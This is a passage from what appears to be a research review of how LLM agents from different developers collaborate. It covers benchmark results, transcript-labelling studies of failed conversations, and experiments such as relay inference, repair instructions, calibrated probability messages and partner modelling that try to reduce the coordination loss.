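Paliskara and colleagues improved both models' results by telling agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts they heard from other callers, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both new rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not receive these instructions and might also have improved with them.

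Direct messages did not always help in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes. In the comparable runs, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

In each personal-assistant scenario, one user makes a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the final order was nearly always sent this request, but had it in its context in only 47–67% of runs because it could check out before reading new messages. It honoured the request in 56–68% of runs where the request was in its context and in 19–36% of runs where it was not.

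The most effective fixes changed the booking platform. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases without changes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 45.5% of the time and Sonnet 5 teams 30.3%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised these figures to 73.1% and 62.3%. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. A platform can impose the same block on agents from any company, without access to their instructions or agreement from their developers. The block does not ensure that agents act on what they read, since some failed with the request already in context.

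### Missing facts and different users

A coordinator differs from a team because it knows every user's request and serves everyone at once. The clinic makes it possible to partly separate these two differences because each medical situation appears in two versions. In one version, a single call gives all the facts about the patient's urgency. In the other, the facts arrive over two to five calls, so different agents may hold different parts. The table gives the coordinator's lead over the team in percentage points.

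| Model | Facts in one call | Facts scattered | Added by scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 35.7 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 25.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.6 | 8.4 | −1.2 |

For the two GPT models, most of the team's loss appeared only when the facts about a patient were scattered across agents. Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max lost nearly as much when one agent had all the facts about its patient. Opus 5 agents often had the information and didn't use it. When they failed to book a patient whose facts were scattered, the responsible agent had every relevant fact by its last action in 57% of cases. When Sonnet 5 agents failed to book such a patient, any single agent had received all the facts in only 47% of cases.

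The loss that remains when the facts arrive together seems better explained by uncertainty about what the clinic allowed than by competition between patients. An agent serving one patient should be more willing than a neutral coordinator to move another patient's appointment, but Opus 5 agents were often reluctant to do so. Clearer instructions largely solved the problem, even though each agent still served its own patient.

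Competition is more plausible in the merge queue, because an agent may have to give up its own user's change. That might be why Sonnet 5 needed an explicit instruction to drop the last change. But the release manager's list both showed agents which changes mattered most and gave them a reason to put the release ahead of their own users. To separate these effects, researchers could tell one group of agents the value of each change while leaving each agent to act for its own user, and give another group a shared goal without revealing the values.

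Yao and colleagues' trading game suggested that knowing a partner's goals is not always enough. The budget and booking results show that an agent may also fail to act, or act before it reads a message, so revealing more information will not help every team.

### Agents in everyday use

Very little field data has been published on how well agents from different companies work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that developers barely measure multi-agent ability in the reports they publish with new models. The exceptions are some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a vending-machine simulation.

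Companies have reported good results from systems they control. In 2025, Anthropic said a research system with Claude Opus 4 directing several Claude Sonnet 4 agents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The system did especially well on questions it could pursue in several directions at once, which fits the gains Kim and colleagues found in financial analysis. The team mixed two models, but Anthropic made both and designed how they divide the work. Some of the gain may also come from using more computation than a single agent would.

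The AI Village, a public project in which agents running different companies' models work alongside each other, is closer to the case of independently built partners. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how one agent's false claim can enter the group's notes, where other agents base decisions on it. A false report in the maze lasts for one conversation, but one in shared notes can mislead agents that join much later. These observations show that the failure happens, but not how often or whether mixing models makes it more likely.

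Booking sites and code-hosting services could measure collaboration between independently built agents by recording which models take part in each joint task and how the task ends. They may not know which models are involved, though, because protocols such as A2A let agents work together without revealing which models they run.

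## What transcripts show about failed collaboration

A score shows that a pair of agents failed but not where their conversation went wrong, so several research groups have labelled transcripts and compared failures with successes. Failed pairs combine what they know less often, and they often carry on after clear evidence of a mistake. It is harder to show that these habits cause the failures, because language models did most of the labelling and a weak model or a hard task could produce both the habit and the failure.

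### How researchers label conversations

Researchers usually choose a behaviour, such as asking the partner a factual question, and have a language model mark whether it occurs in each transcript. They then check whether the marked conversations score better or worse than the rest. This can show how common the behaviour is and whether it correlates with success, but not what would have happened if the same agents had behaved differently.

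The labels may also be wrong, especially when they concern what the partners believe. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of four people building a Lego structure. Three of them each saw one side of the target and told the fourth what to build. Three language models then inferred the group's shared beliefs from an annotated record of speech, gestures and actions, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a rule-based method. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the best model averaged 0.36. The rules are not a reliable standard either, since the beliefs inferred with them matched the final structure at only 0.37.

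Judging whether an agent listed its map is much easier than judging what a group believes. But anyone, human or model, who reads a whole transcript sees roughly how it ended, and may judge an early message more harshly if the pair later walked into a wall.

### Opening messages and copied styles

When o3 opens a conversation in the split-map maze, it lists its whole half-map and then asks where its partner thinks it is. Davidson and colleagues point out that o3 also makes the list unambiguous by stating that row 0 and column 0 are at the top left and that coordinates give the row first. The two Grok-3 agents, by contrast, never agreed on how to read coordinates.

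GPT-4.1-mini describes only the cells next to the start. It explains the symbols for the start, the goal and hidden cells but gives no coordinates.

o3 is less thorough when GPT-4.1-mini opens. In one exchange, GPT-4.1-mini suggests moving right "to reveal more of the maze", although moving never reveals anything in this task. o3 agrees without correcting the mistake. It gives the new position by row and column and mentions a few open cells, but it neither lists its map nor asks for its partner's, and it proposes another step to the right. Davidson and colleagues call this imitation, and they also saw GPT-4.1-mini adopt o3's conventions when o3 opened.

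Imitation could help explain why this pair scores higher when o3 opens. But the evidence for imitation is a few selected exchanges, with no count of how often it happens. o3 may also have been responding more to the situation than to its partner's style. It had a concrete proposal to answer and instructions to hurry, so agreeing to a safe step was the quickest reply.

### The grounding score

To test whether such differences matter more generally, Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash label about 2,600 maze conversations. These covered 53 pairings of 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. For each agent, the labels record three grounding acts: agreeing on the start and goal, sharing its map, and trying to merge the two maps. The *grounding score* is

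$$X = \frac{R + \text{number of grounding acts by both agents}}{8},$$

where $R$ is 2 if the pair reconciled its maps at the outset, 1 if it did so gradually and 0 if it never did. Two agents can perform up to six acts between them, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose both agents agree on the start and goal and both share their maps, which makes four acts. Neither tries to write a merged map, but they settle conflicting cells as they go, so $R = 1$. The score is then $(1+4)/8 = 0.625$.

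The Grok-3 pair could receive that score too. Both agents gave the same coordinates for the start and goal, listed cells from their maps, and discussed the first conflicting cell. They still agreed to walk into a wall, but this might not lower their score, because it has no item for agreeing on the order of coordinates. Merging can count for half of the total, through the two agents' attempts and $R$. The score therefore depends more on how far the agents pooled their maps than on whether they understood each other.

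Across the 53 pairings, the average grounding score had a correlation of 0.69 with the average weighted outcome. The average weighted outcome was also higher in conversations where the agents planned more than three moves ahead (0.75) than in those where they planned only locally (0.47).

#### Does grounding work through planning?

An agent can't plan a reliable route until it knows what is on its partner's map. Davidson and colleagues therefore used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an association passes through an intermediate step. They controlled for the models' developers and strength, whether the two models were identical, maze difficulty and message length.

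Going from a grounding score of 0 to 1 raised the estimated probability of planning ahead by 0.69. At a given grounding score, planning ahead was associated with a weighted outcome 0.17 higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between grounding and outcome, through planning, of about 0.12, which is about 38% of the total association of 0.30.

In a further model, the value of planning could vary with grounding. With no grounding, planning ahead made no reliable difference (an estimated −0.04). With full grounding, it was associated with a gain of 0.24. At the example's grounding score of 0.625, the estimated gain is about 0.13. This makes sense, since agents that plan a long route through cells neither has asked about are guessing.

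These estimates could still reflect an unmeasured cause that affects both planning and success. In a sensitivity check, the path through planning stayed statistically reliable only while the correlation between the unexplained parts of planning and success was below 0.18. Davidson and colleagues call this threshold moderate and warn that a single unmeasured cause could weaken the result.

General ability may partly explain why pairs that share their maps score higher. The analysis controls for ability with three tiers, but the middle tier contains both Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does far better than Grok-3 when each is paired with a copy of itself. A better model within a tier might share its map more often, plan further ahead and misread fewer cells, so its pairs would score higher even if sharing the map contributed little.

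An early failure could also cause a low grounding score, because a pair that steps into a wall on its second move has little time left to reconcile its maps.

The size of the effect also depends on which model labelled the conversations. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels, every result kept its direction, but the path through planning shrank to about a third. When three models relabelled 250 of the conversations, their labels agreed fairly well on the total score, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.79, but less well on some individual acts. These checks only compare models with one another, so they would miss mistakes that all the models make.

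### Why agents disagree

About half of the labelled maze conversations contained a disagreement. Davidson and colleagues separated factual disputes (about what a cell contains or whether a move is legal) from disputes about strategy or the meaning of a term.

Pairs of identical models had 0.60 times the odds of any disagreement that comparable mixed pairs had, where the odds are the chance of a disagreement divided by the chance of none. For example, if mixed pairs disagreed in 60% of conversations, identical pairs would disagree in about 47%. Pairs of different models from the same developer did not disagree reliably less than pairs from different developers.

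Davidson and colleagues conclude that pairs of identical models disagree less often than pairs of different models, but about the same things. Among conversations with a disagreement, disputes over strategy and meaning were about as likely in either kind of pair, with an odds ratio of 0.97. The conclusion that they disagree about the same things seems less true of facts, since identical pairs had 0.66 times the odds of a factual dispute.

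Disagreements involving strong models were more often about strategy or meaning. The odds that a disagreement was about one of these were 61% higher with a strong model in the second position than with a medium one. The increase was similar but less certain for strong models in the first position.

Disagreement can help a pair correct a mistake. In one exchange, Grok-3-mini proposes moving to (2,2), and Gemini 2.5 Flash objects that its map shows a wall there. Grok-3-mini replies that the map Gemini shared has an open cell there. Gemini checks, admits that it misread its own map, and the two continue. Grok-3-mini could catch the error only because Gemini had already shared its map.

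A pair with fewer disputes may be failing to notice its mistakes. The odds of a factual dispute were about 40% lower when a strong or weak model opened the conversation than when a medium one did. Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong models explain their maps well enough to prevent confusion, while weak ones tend to go along with whatever their partner says. Two copies of one model may also misread a notation in the same way and agree on the wrong cell. A count of disagreements can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators would also need to record whether each dispute was justified and whether the agents resolved it correctly.

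### Four stages of a failed conversation

The most detailed account of how pairs fail comes from Sun and colleagues, who examined all 32 of their tasks, not only the mazes. They had GPT-4o-mini describe what went wrong in failed same-model runs, without giving it any categories. A program sorted 700 of these descriptions into 16 groups by their wording, and the researchers arranged the groups into four stages. Another labelling step then marked whether each run met each stage's condition.

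| Stage | What the pair must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Base every claim on information that one of the agents has | A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports six walls with their row and column numbers swapped |
| Querying | Ask the partner for a specific fact at least once | Two copies of GPT-4o-mini announce clues in turn and fill in 1 of 12 puzzle cells correctly |
| Integration | State the combined facts before making the decisive claim | Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro end a maze run after agreeing on one step |
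| Re-derivation | Have the receiving agent rework the answer before either one ends the run | A copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends its route through a cell that its own combined map marks as a wall |

"Grounding" is narrower here than in Clark and Brennan's account, covering whether a claim has a source but not whether both partners understand it. The distinction matters for the swapped walls, which Sun and colleagues treat as invented. The agent may have been writing the column first, in which case its list was right in its own notation. The start at (0,0) and the goal at (6,6), which are the same in either order, would have hidden the mismatch, as they did for Grok-3. The partner corrected some coordinates but never challenged the list of walls, because its own view showed none. The error could therefore be a misunderstanding about notation rather than a made-up fact, and the two would need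 different remedies.

Assigning failures to stages also takes judgement. Sun and colleagues place one group of descriptions, in which agents moved without confirming the layout, under integration. They place another, in which agents failed to confirm where the walls were, under querying, although asking a partner the same question might have prevented either failure.

#### How often each stage goes wrong

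Successful runs met the conditions more often than failed ones. Nearly all successes were grounded, while many failures contained at least one claim without a source. The difference in querying was largest on constraint puzzles, where successful pairs asked about limits that only their partner knew. Integration mattered most on spatial tasks.

Sun and colleagues report that about 13% of failed runs missed none of the four stages, 20% missed one and 67% missed two or more (22% missed all four). A pair can therefore complete every stage and still fail, perhaps by combining correct facts into a wrong answer.

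Calling the four stages a *cascade* suggests that each depends on the one before. The figures only partly support this. Integration and re-derivation tend to fail together. Of the runs that missed at least one of them, 67% missed both, and no failed run missed only integration. But 14% of failed runs missed only querying, so their agents combined and rechecked information without asking for it. Agents often send their whole view unprompted, which may leave nothing to ask.

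#### How reliable the labels are

Unlike the maze labels, these labels were checked against human judgement. Four experts labelled 100 runs without knowing the models involved, the runs' scores or the automatic judge's labels. Agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for grounding, 0.65 for querying, 0.69 for integration and 0.57 for re-derivation. The automatic judge's agreement with the experts' majority view was 0.71, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.51, respectively.

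The labels for querying and integration therefore seem reasonably sound, but the grounding label is less so. Sun and colleagues say grounding separates failures from successes most cleanly, yet the experts agreed least about it. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of finding every unsupported value in a long chain of deductions.

#### Predicting the loss

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the loss for each combination of model and task from simple features of the conversations, including length, words of agreement, how much of each view the agents disclosed, and how often they used coordinates. The regression also accounted for the model and the task family. They tested its predictions only on tasks they had not used to fit it.

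The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.475, so they accounted for just under half of the variation in the loss. This shows that the loss follows regular patterns across tasks. It is weaker evidence that conversation causes the loss, because some of the most important inputs were the names of the weakest models, and whether a task was a constraint puzzle also helped predict the loss. When Sun and colleagues left out a whole model instead of a task, the regression could still rank the losses but could not predict their size.

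The result provides even less evidence about the four stages, since adding their labels to the regression brought no meaningful improvement beyond integration. The figure also concerns average losses, so it doesn't mean that anyone could read one conversation and predict with similar accuracy whether it would fail.

### Repeated mistakes in visual puzzles

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, studied mistakes in 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agents could look at screenshots, use tools and exchange messages, with a limit of 30 turns. Each of four tasks accounts for 100 conversations:

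| Task | What the agents must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | One describes four abstract shapes in order, and the other picks them out | 34% |
| Map Task | One sees the map and directs the other, who moves without seeing it | 55% |
| Grid Coordination | Both see a grid and a target pattern, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73% |
| Scene Comparison | Each sees a different version of a picture, and they find the four missing objects | 80% |

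There was no solo control, so these rates include GPT-4o's difficulty in reading images as well as any difficulty in working together.

GPT-4o also looked for errors in the transcripts, including those of successful attempts, and found 1,621. Hernandez and Wilson grouped its descriptions into six types. Poor verification, such as declaring a task finished too early, was the most common at 35%. In one grid, the checking tool reported a remaining difference, and both agents decided the tool was wrong. Failure to use feedback made up 21%, unclear communication 17% and losing track of progress 15%. Spatial reasoning errors and misread images accounted for about 6% each.

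Failure to use feedback was the problem most closely tied to the outcome, appearing in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. In one tangram puzzle, an agent submitted a sequence and learned that two shapes were wrong. It tried another sequence, which also had two wrong, and then resubmitted the first one.

The difference between failures and successes probably overstates how much this habit matters. Almost two thirds of the feedback errors came from the tangram task, which was also the hardest and produced 66 of the 158 failures. Also, a pair that gets the answer right at once receives no negative feedback to ignore. The association remained when Hernandez and Wilson controlled for task and the other types of error, but those controls can't remove differences in difficulty between puzzles within a task.

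Hernandez and Wilson found verification errors, or mistakes made while checking, in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of failed ones. Pairs that check more have more chances to make these errors, so this result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding, based on whether agents checked at all, that successful pairs rechecked their answers more. Many of the errors also came from the two easiest tasks. In the analysis that controlled for task and other errors, verification errors were associated with failure.

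### When talking lowers success

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) compares pairs of agents that could talk to each other with pairs that could not, whereas the studies discussed so far compare conversations with one another. A simulated robot and humanoid had to do household tasks together, such as moving objects between rooms. They started in different rooms, and each knew only what it had seen itself or heard from its partner. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects.

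Sending a message used up an agent's turn to act in one version but not in another. The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 80 tasks.

| | All goals met | Average share of goals met | Both chose the same action | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 71% | 76% | 94% | 0 |
| Messages that cost a turn | 53% | 72% | 2% | 4 |
| Free messages | 41% | 52% | 22% | 13 |

Talking almost eliminated duplicated actions, but the agents finished fewer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large showed the same pattern. Across the three models, messages that used up a turn reduced duplicated actions by 41 to 93 percentage points and task success by 5 to 37 points.

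Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the failures on what the agents said. Roughly two thirds of the objects and places they mentioned were ones neither agent had seen. In a task with free messages, the robot said in its first message that it had moved an electric kettle to the entryway. Its partner reported that it couldn't find the kettle, then confirmed that the job was done. When the robot later said it didn't know where the kettle was, the partner insisted that they had finished that step. The pair met none of its goals, compared with 83% on the same task without messages.

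However, agents can mention an unseen object without making a false claim. The instructions name objects before the agents find them, so a sensible plan may refer to things that nobody has seen yet. In one task, messages raised the share of goals met from a third to all of them, yet a status report named four objects, two of which counted as unseen by either agent. A simple program identified these mentions by searching for the simulator's exact object names. When GPT-4.1-mini checked 60 messages, it found more than three times as many mentions, mostly of unseen objects, because agents often wrote "the lamp" instead of its official name.

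The results also suggest other reasons for the loss. When sending a message used up a turn, the rate of complete success fell by 18 points, but the average share of goals met fell by only 4. This fits another problem in the transcripts, in which one agent declares a phase finished, the other confirms it, and both stop too early. Duplicated effort may have done little harm, since the agents had 10,000 simulator steps and two agents looking for the same cup back each other up.

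The researchers varied whether agents could talk, so they can say with some confidence that dialogue lowered success in this set-up. They did not vary how often agents mentioned unseen objects, so it is less certain that these mentions explain the drop. All three models were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may make fewer false claims.

### Comparing the explanations

In all four studies, some agents had enough information to notice a mistake but carried on. The Grok-3 agents had conflicting lists of walls, the puzzle agents had a tool that showed the grid was wrong, and the robots had each other's reports of a missing kettle. Davidson and colleagues found that pairs did better when they combined their information before acting. Sun and colleagues found the same in tasks well beyond the maze, which gives the result some added support.

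The similar vocabulary can make the studies seem to agree more than they do. "Grounding" means pooling maps in the maze score, having a source for each claim in the four-stage account, and communicating clearly in the puzzle study. A model could improve on one of these and get worse on another. The evidence behind the labels differs too:

| Study | Agents | Who labelled the conversations | Check on the labels |
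|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 13 models in 53 pairings | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Other models |
| Sun and colleagues | Same-model pairs of 11 models, plus a few mixed pairs | A language model | Four experts, on 100 runs |
| Hernandez and Wilson | Two copies of GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Researchers refined the names of the error types |
| Dongre and Hakkani-Tür | Same-model pairs of three models | A program that searches for object names | GPT-4.1-mini, on 60 messages |

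Mixed pairs seem to fail in much the same way as same-model pairs. When Sun and colleagues applied their four stages to pairs of different models, each stage again distinguished failures from successes. Mixed pairs asked more questions on spatial and relational tasks, perhaps because a less familiar style made gaps in the information more obvious. The similarity in failures is further evidence that most of the loss does not come from combining models made by different companies.

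Researchers could remove some of the doubt about causes without changing how the agents behave. If labellers saw only the first few messages, the ending could not influence their judgement, and an early failure could not lower the score for later behaviour. Comparing many runs of the same maze by the same two models would also hold difficulty and ability fixed. If the runs that began with a full exchange of maps still did better, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to stronger models or easier mazes.

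## Experiments that try to reduce the loss

Researchers have raised joint scores without retraining a model by changing who writes the first message, what the agents' instructions contain or what form their messages take. This suggests that part of the loss comes from how agents converse, since a better opening message does not make a model better at solving mazes. However, some changes, such as an instruction to recheck the answer, could also help a model working alone. To show that such a change improves collaboration in particular, researchers would also need to test it on a lone agent, which they rarely do in these experiments.

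A company that controls only one agent also needs to know whether a method works when the partner doesn't adopt it, but most of the experiments changed both agents.

### A strong model for the opening

In *relay inference*, one model handles some turns of a conversation before another takes over its role. Davidson and colleagues considered a company whose agent must work with another party's agent, which runs a cheap, weak model. They asked whether the company could pay for a strong model during only part of the conversation.

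The researchers used o3 as the strong model and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weak ones. In one version, o3 started a maze conversation with a weak model. After 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns, the researchers froze the transcript and another copy of the weak model replaced o3. In the other version, two copies of the weak model started the conversation, and o3 replaced one of them at the same points. The researchers ran each pairing at least 100 times per handover point.

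When the handover came after two turns, o3 had written only one message, but that message substantially improved the results of both weak models. o3 had seen only its own half-map, so it could not have given them the whole route. Davidson and colleagues explain that its message settled the coordinates and frame of reference, so the weak models mostly had to follow instructions.

This is good evidence that the weak models could collaborate better than they usually do. But o3's opening also gives half the map as a list of coordinates, so the weak models don't have to read those cells off the grid. Researchers could test whether the opening needs a strong model by having a program write the same list.

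Adding o3 helped less when the weak models had already talked for longer. Davidson and colleagues think this is because o3 copies the style of the conversation it joins. Another possible reason is that the weak models had sometimes walked into a wall without knowing it before o3 joined. Looking only at transcripts in which every move before that point was legal would help separate the two explanations.

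Only one side has to adopt relay inference, but that side needs access to a strong model and its agent must write first. The experiment covers only one strong model and two weak ones. After an early handover, both agents ran the same weak model, so it is unclear how well o3's opening would help two different weak models work together.

### Instructions aimed at each failure

Sun and colleagues added four clauses to both agents' instructions, one for each stage in their account of failed conversations. The first requires an agent to give a source for every value or position, either its own view or a numbered message from its partner. Anything without a source counts as an assumption and may not appear in the final answer. The second requires the agent to use its second message to ask for one specific fact. The third requires a summary of the facts from both views, and what follows from them,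 before either agent proposes an answer. The fourth lets an agent end the conversation only after its partner has reworked the answer step by step, and replying "I agree" does not count.

The table shows how much of the original loss same-model pairs recovered with all four clauses, and with each one left out.

| Instructions | Spatial | Relational | Constraint | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
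| All four clauses | 27% | 41% | 53% | 38% |
| Without citing sources | 37% | −2% | 46% | 28% |
| Without the question | 12% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Without the combined summary | 30% | 28% | 55% | 36% |
| Without reworking the answer | 2% | 3% | 29% | 10% |

The margin of error for the full set is 14 percentage points over all tasks, but 38 points for relational tasks and 32 for constraint tasks, so most differences within a task family are uncertain. The clearest result is that leaving out the reworking of the answer reduces overall recovery from 38% to 10%.

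In the transcripts, combining the two views was the best predictor of success among the four stages, and reworking the answer added almost nothing to the prediction. In the experiment, however, leaving out the combined summary made little difference. Pairs may still have combined their information because the other clauses encouraged it, but the result shows why a habit that accompanies success may be a poor target for an intervention.

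Part of the measured loss on spatial tasks may come from explicitly telling only the lone agent to review its answer. The clause that gave pairs a similar chance to review accounts for nearly all of the gain on these tasks. Sun and colleagues did not give the clauses to lone agents, who might have improved as well.

With the clauses, the average conversation shortened from 18.2 turns to 15.9, so extra turns do not explain why the clauses worked. But the agents wrote 43% more text, so they may have benefited from doing more of their reasoning in writing.

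Sun and colleagues report these gains by task family but not by model. The pairs were probably fairly weak, since they averaged 0.402 without the clauses, compared with about 0.62 for all 11 models across the suite. In that comparison, which covers 31 tasks, the clauses raised the score by 0.037, about half of the 0.079 in the main results. A pair of GPT-5s has much less to gain, because it loses only 6% to begin with.

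A builder acting alone could make its agent cite sources and ask questions. The other two clauses depend partly on the partner, which has to reject unsupported proposals and rework the answer. To measure how much one side can achieve, researchers could give the clauses to neither agent, to each agent alone, and to both.

#### Repair instructions for visual puzzles

Hernandez and Wilson tried a similar approach with pairs of GPT-4o, adding six instructions based on the errors they had found. Both agents had to treat first impressions as hypotheses, admit uncertainty, change one thing at a time, analyse all feedback, switch strategy after two failures and describe things precisely. The new runs had 50 conversations per task, compared with 100 before.

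| Task | Original success | With instructions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangram Reference | 34% | 46% | 0.16 |
| Map Task | 55% | 68% | 0.16 |
| Grid Coordination | 73% | 80% | 0.42 |
| Scene Comparison | 80% | 88% | 0.26 |
| All tasks | 60.5% | 70.5% | 0.019 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the instructions had no effect. The overall improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but no single task provides convincing evidence.

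The instructions came from errors on the same four tasks, and one instruction explains how to interpret "4/4 wrong", which closely resembles the feedback in the tangram task. They might therefore work less well on new problems. Several, such as never resubmitting a failed answer, would also help someone solving a puzzle alone, and there was no solo control. Most concern an agent's own behaviour, so one builder could adopt them without the partner's help, but Hernandez and Wilson tested them only with both agents using them.

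### Sending probabilities instead of explanations

Shi and colleagues had agents send only one of two things in each round: the move the agent thought best, or a probability for every possible move. After a fixed number of rounds, the pair took the last agent's preferred move.

A small example shows why probabilities can carry more information. Three hidden numbers, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice knows the first and third, and Bob knows the second. They must choose between actions 0 and 1, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

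$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Suppose the numbers are +1, −1 and +1. Then $p = 0.45$, so action 0 is better. Alice does not know $b_2$, so the last two terms average to zero for her and she sends 0.70. Bob infers that $b_1$ is +1, adds what he knows and sends 0.55. Alice infers $b_2$ from this and arrives at 0.45, the correct probability.

If they send only actions, Alice chooses 1 and so does Bob. Bob would have chosen 1 whatever his number was, so Alice learns nothing from his reply and chooses 1 again. With these weights, exchanging actions leads to the worse choice a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that exchanging exact probabilities gives the final speaker the same probability that someone who sees everything would have, if each message identifies all the earlier terms in the sum.

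#### Correcting unreliable probabilities

Language models do not report exact probabilities. Their reports may be too confident or drift towards whatever the partner just sent. Probabilities are *calibrated* if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues also want these probabilities to remain accurate after taking the partner's previous message into account.

The algorithm uses mazes with known solutions. In the first round, it collects the agents' raw probabilities and trains a small network to turn them into better predictions of the correct move. The partner receives the corrected probabilities. In each later round, the algorithm trains another network using the new raw probabilities and the previous corrected ones.

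In the model with hidden numbers, Shi and colleagues prove that an ideal correction recovers the exact probability as long as the distortion has not erased the information. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect previous message. It does not guarantee good moves in a real maze, where an agent's report may contain little useful information to recover.

The experiment used two older models (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini) and two newer ones (GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano) on 30 mazes, with ten runs each. Sending raw probabilities worked only slightly better than sending a single move for GPT-4.1-mini, and no better for the other three models. After four rounds, correcting the probabilities at least doubled every model's average success rate.

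Much of this gain may have little to do with communication. The start was always in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, so the correct move was right or down 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule that replaced any preference for left or up with equal chances of right and down did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule. The correction also applies to the final message, which decides the move, so it can improve the result even if the partner learns nothing from earlier messages.

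#### How this differs from a conversation

Corrected probabilities also worked better than unrestricted messages. Pairs using unrestricted messages almost never finished a maze, even when both agents were GPT-5.4-nano, which solved over 85% of complete mazes alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that more information does not necessarily help.

But in the unrestricted version, each agent sees only its partner's latest message, unlike in an ordinary two-way conversation. A probability suits this arrangement because it can summarise the discussion so far in a few numbers. The agents in the unrestricted version also had no correction to steer them right and down. A fairer comparison would let them keep the whole transcript and apply the same correction to their final moves.

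Both agents must send probabilities for the same set of moves, and training the corrections requires examples with known answers. The method could suit a narrow, repeated task, such as two firms' agents choosing among fixed delivery slots, but not an open-ended conversation with a new partner.

### Tracking what the partner is doing

An agent can also adapt to its partner without help from the partner's builder. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built such an agent for a kitchen game related to Overcooked. They paired it with 12 programs it had not played with before, which had different preferences, such as washing dishes or fetching rice.

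The agent keeps a probability for each task the partner might be doing and updates it after every visible action. If the partner does something that the most likely task cannot easily explain, the agent may stop and prompt its language model for a new plan. It does this only if it was confident in its previous guess, so that it doesn't change plans after every odd movement.

In the open kitchen, a GPT-4o agent with this system guessed its partner's task correctly 79% of the time, compared with 78% for ProAgent, an existing language-model agent. But after a correct guess, ProAgent chose an unsuitable task for itself 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. The improvement therefore came from acting better on the guess. Agents in the clinic bookings had the same weakness when they failed to book despite having all the relevant facts about a patient.

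Goel and colleagues also tested the two uses of the guess separately. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent averaged 1,080 points without the guess and 1,190 when the language model could read it. It averaged 1,405 when it used the guess only to decide when to replan, and 1,533 when it used the guess for both. Scores varied widely between runs, and the benefit was smaller or absent in some other settings.

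Agents trained specifically for the game did better than the GPT-4o agent in two of the three kitchens. In one of those two, the cooks cannot finish a dish without each other, and the GPT-4o agent scored close to zero. *NestRL* (2026) found that an agent using a newer model, GPT-6.1, without special training always succeeded with partners that did not adapt. When partners did adapt, whether the GPT-6.1 agent beat specially trained agents depended on the kind of adaptation the partners required.

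Partner modelling is attractive for independently built agents because only one builder has to adopt it. But this version needs a list of possible tasks and a clear view of what the partner does. An agent talking to a supplier sees only messages and would have to infer from them what its partner knows or intends.

### A controller for the conversation

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) puts a controller in charge of group discussions on HiddenBench, where each agent has facts that the others lack. After every message, the agents report how likely they think each answer is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to measure disagreement, repetition, new evidence and hasty consensus. It then asks for a challenge, a clarification, new evidence or a contribution from a quiet agent. It sends requests about disagreement to the agent whose view differs most from the group's,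 and requests for evidence to the one that has spoken least.

Across 12 models, groups with a rule-based controller answered 83% of tasks correctly, compared with about 26% when agents simply took turns. Single agents given all the facts reached about 70%. On a second set of tasks, about group travel, the best controller raised accuracy only from 50% to 67%.

The controller also comes with a statistical guarantee that, with a chosen probability, its choice in any given round will score within a set limit of the best alternative. To find that alternative, the system tries every permitted request in a separate copy of the discussion before each message and scores the results. The limit is based on earlier discussions, so the guarantee assumes that new ones resemble them. It covers the score for one step, not whether the group gets the right answer.

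This check does not seem to explain the higher accuracy, because the rule-based controller averaged about 82% without it for the same 12 models. The controller's direct requests for facts nobody has mentioned probably matter more. Removing the request to quieter agents caused the largest drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues had already obtained a similar improvement without a controller, by putting all of each agent's facts into its first message.

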